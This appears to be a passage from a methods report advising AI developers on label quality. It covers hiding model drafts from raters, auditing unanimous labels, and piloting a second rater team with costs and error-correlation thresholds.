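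**Hiding drafts and other raters' decisions** requires a change to the interface but no new staff. Schroeder's experiment and the screening data from Cooper and colleagues are good evidence that people move towards a suggestion they can see. It is less certain that hiding drafts makes labels more accurate, and skilled translators did better when they had drafts to revise. A developer with specialist raters should test rating with and without visible drafts on items with known answers. Hiding drafts has to come before any comparison of teams, or the second guideline may look useless.

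The developer should audit a random sample of labels after the first few batches, while it can still change the guideline for most of the items. The sample has to include unanimous labels. The project in *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) re-examined the 152 texts on which its three readers split but not the 499 on which they agreed, so it could not determine how many of the unanimous labels were wrong.

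The mathematics of sampling supports this step, but expecting it to lead to a better guideline is a judgment. Kohli examined the sentence pairs that all nine AI judges got wrong and found that 51% of the mistaken answers came from a tendency to report contradictions that weren't there. If raters' shared mistakes are as concentrated, rewriting a single rule could remove many of them.

A pilot with two teams can use the expert labels from the second audit, which checks the new guideline, as its known answers. Three raters with a separately written guideline label the same 385 items, which costs $2,310 plus $40,000 to set up their team. The total is about a quarter of the budget for 10,000 items but less than 3% of the budget for 100,000. A developer with the smaller project should probably spend the money on the guideline instead, unless the second audit still finds many unanimous mistakes.

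If the developer is going to hire a second vendor anyway, that vendor's raters should be the second team. The developer then pays one set-up cost for both a different guideline and a different employer, but won't know which of the two caused any reduction in shared errors. Splitting the order may also slow delivery, since Lambert writes that vendors give priority to large customers.

**The developer should scale up only if the teams make different mistakes.** The evidence for this step comes from software, where separate versions reduced failures by amounts that varied greatly. The developer should compare the two correlations. With 385 items, each estimate could be off by about 0.1. The break-even point in the 10,000-item example is 0.35, so an r_b below about 0.25 is good evidence that the second team is worth its cost. An estimate between 0.25 and 0.45 is inconclusive, and the developer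 can either add items to the pilot or keep one team.

A developer can try challengers on a random fifth of the items at any point in this order after the drafts are gone, and can drop them without changing anything else.
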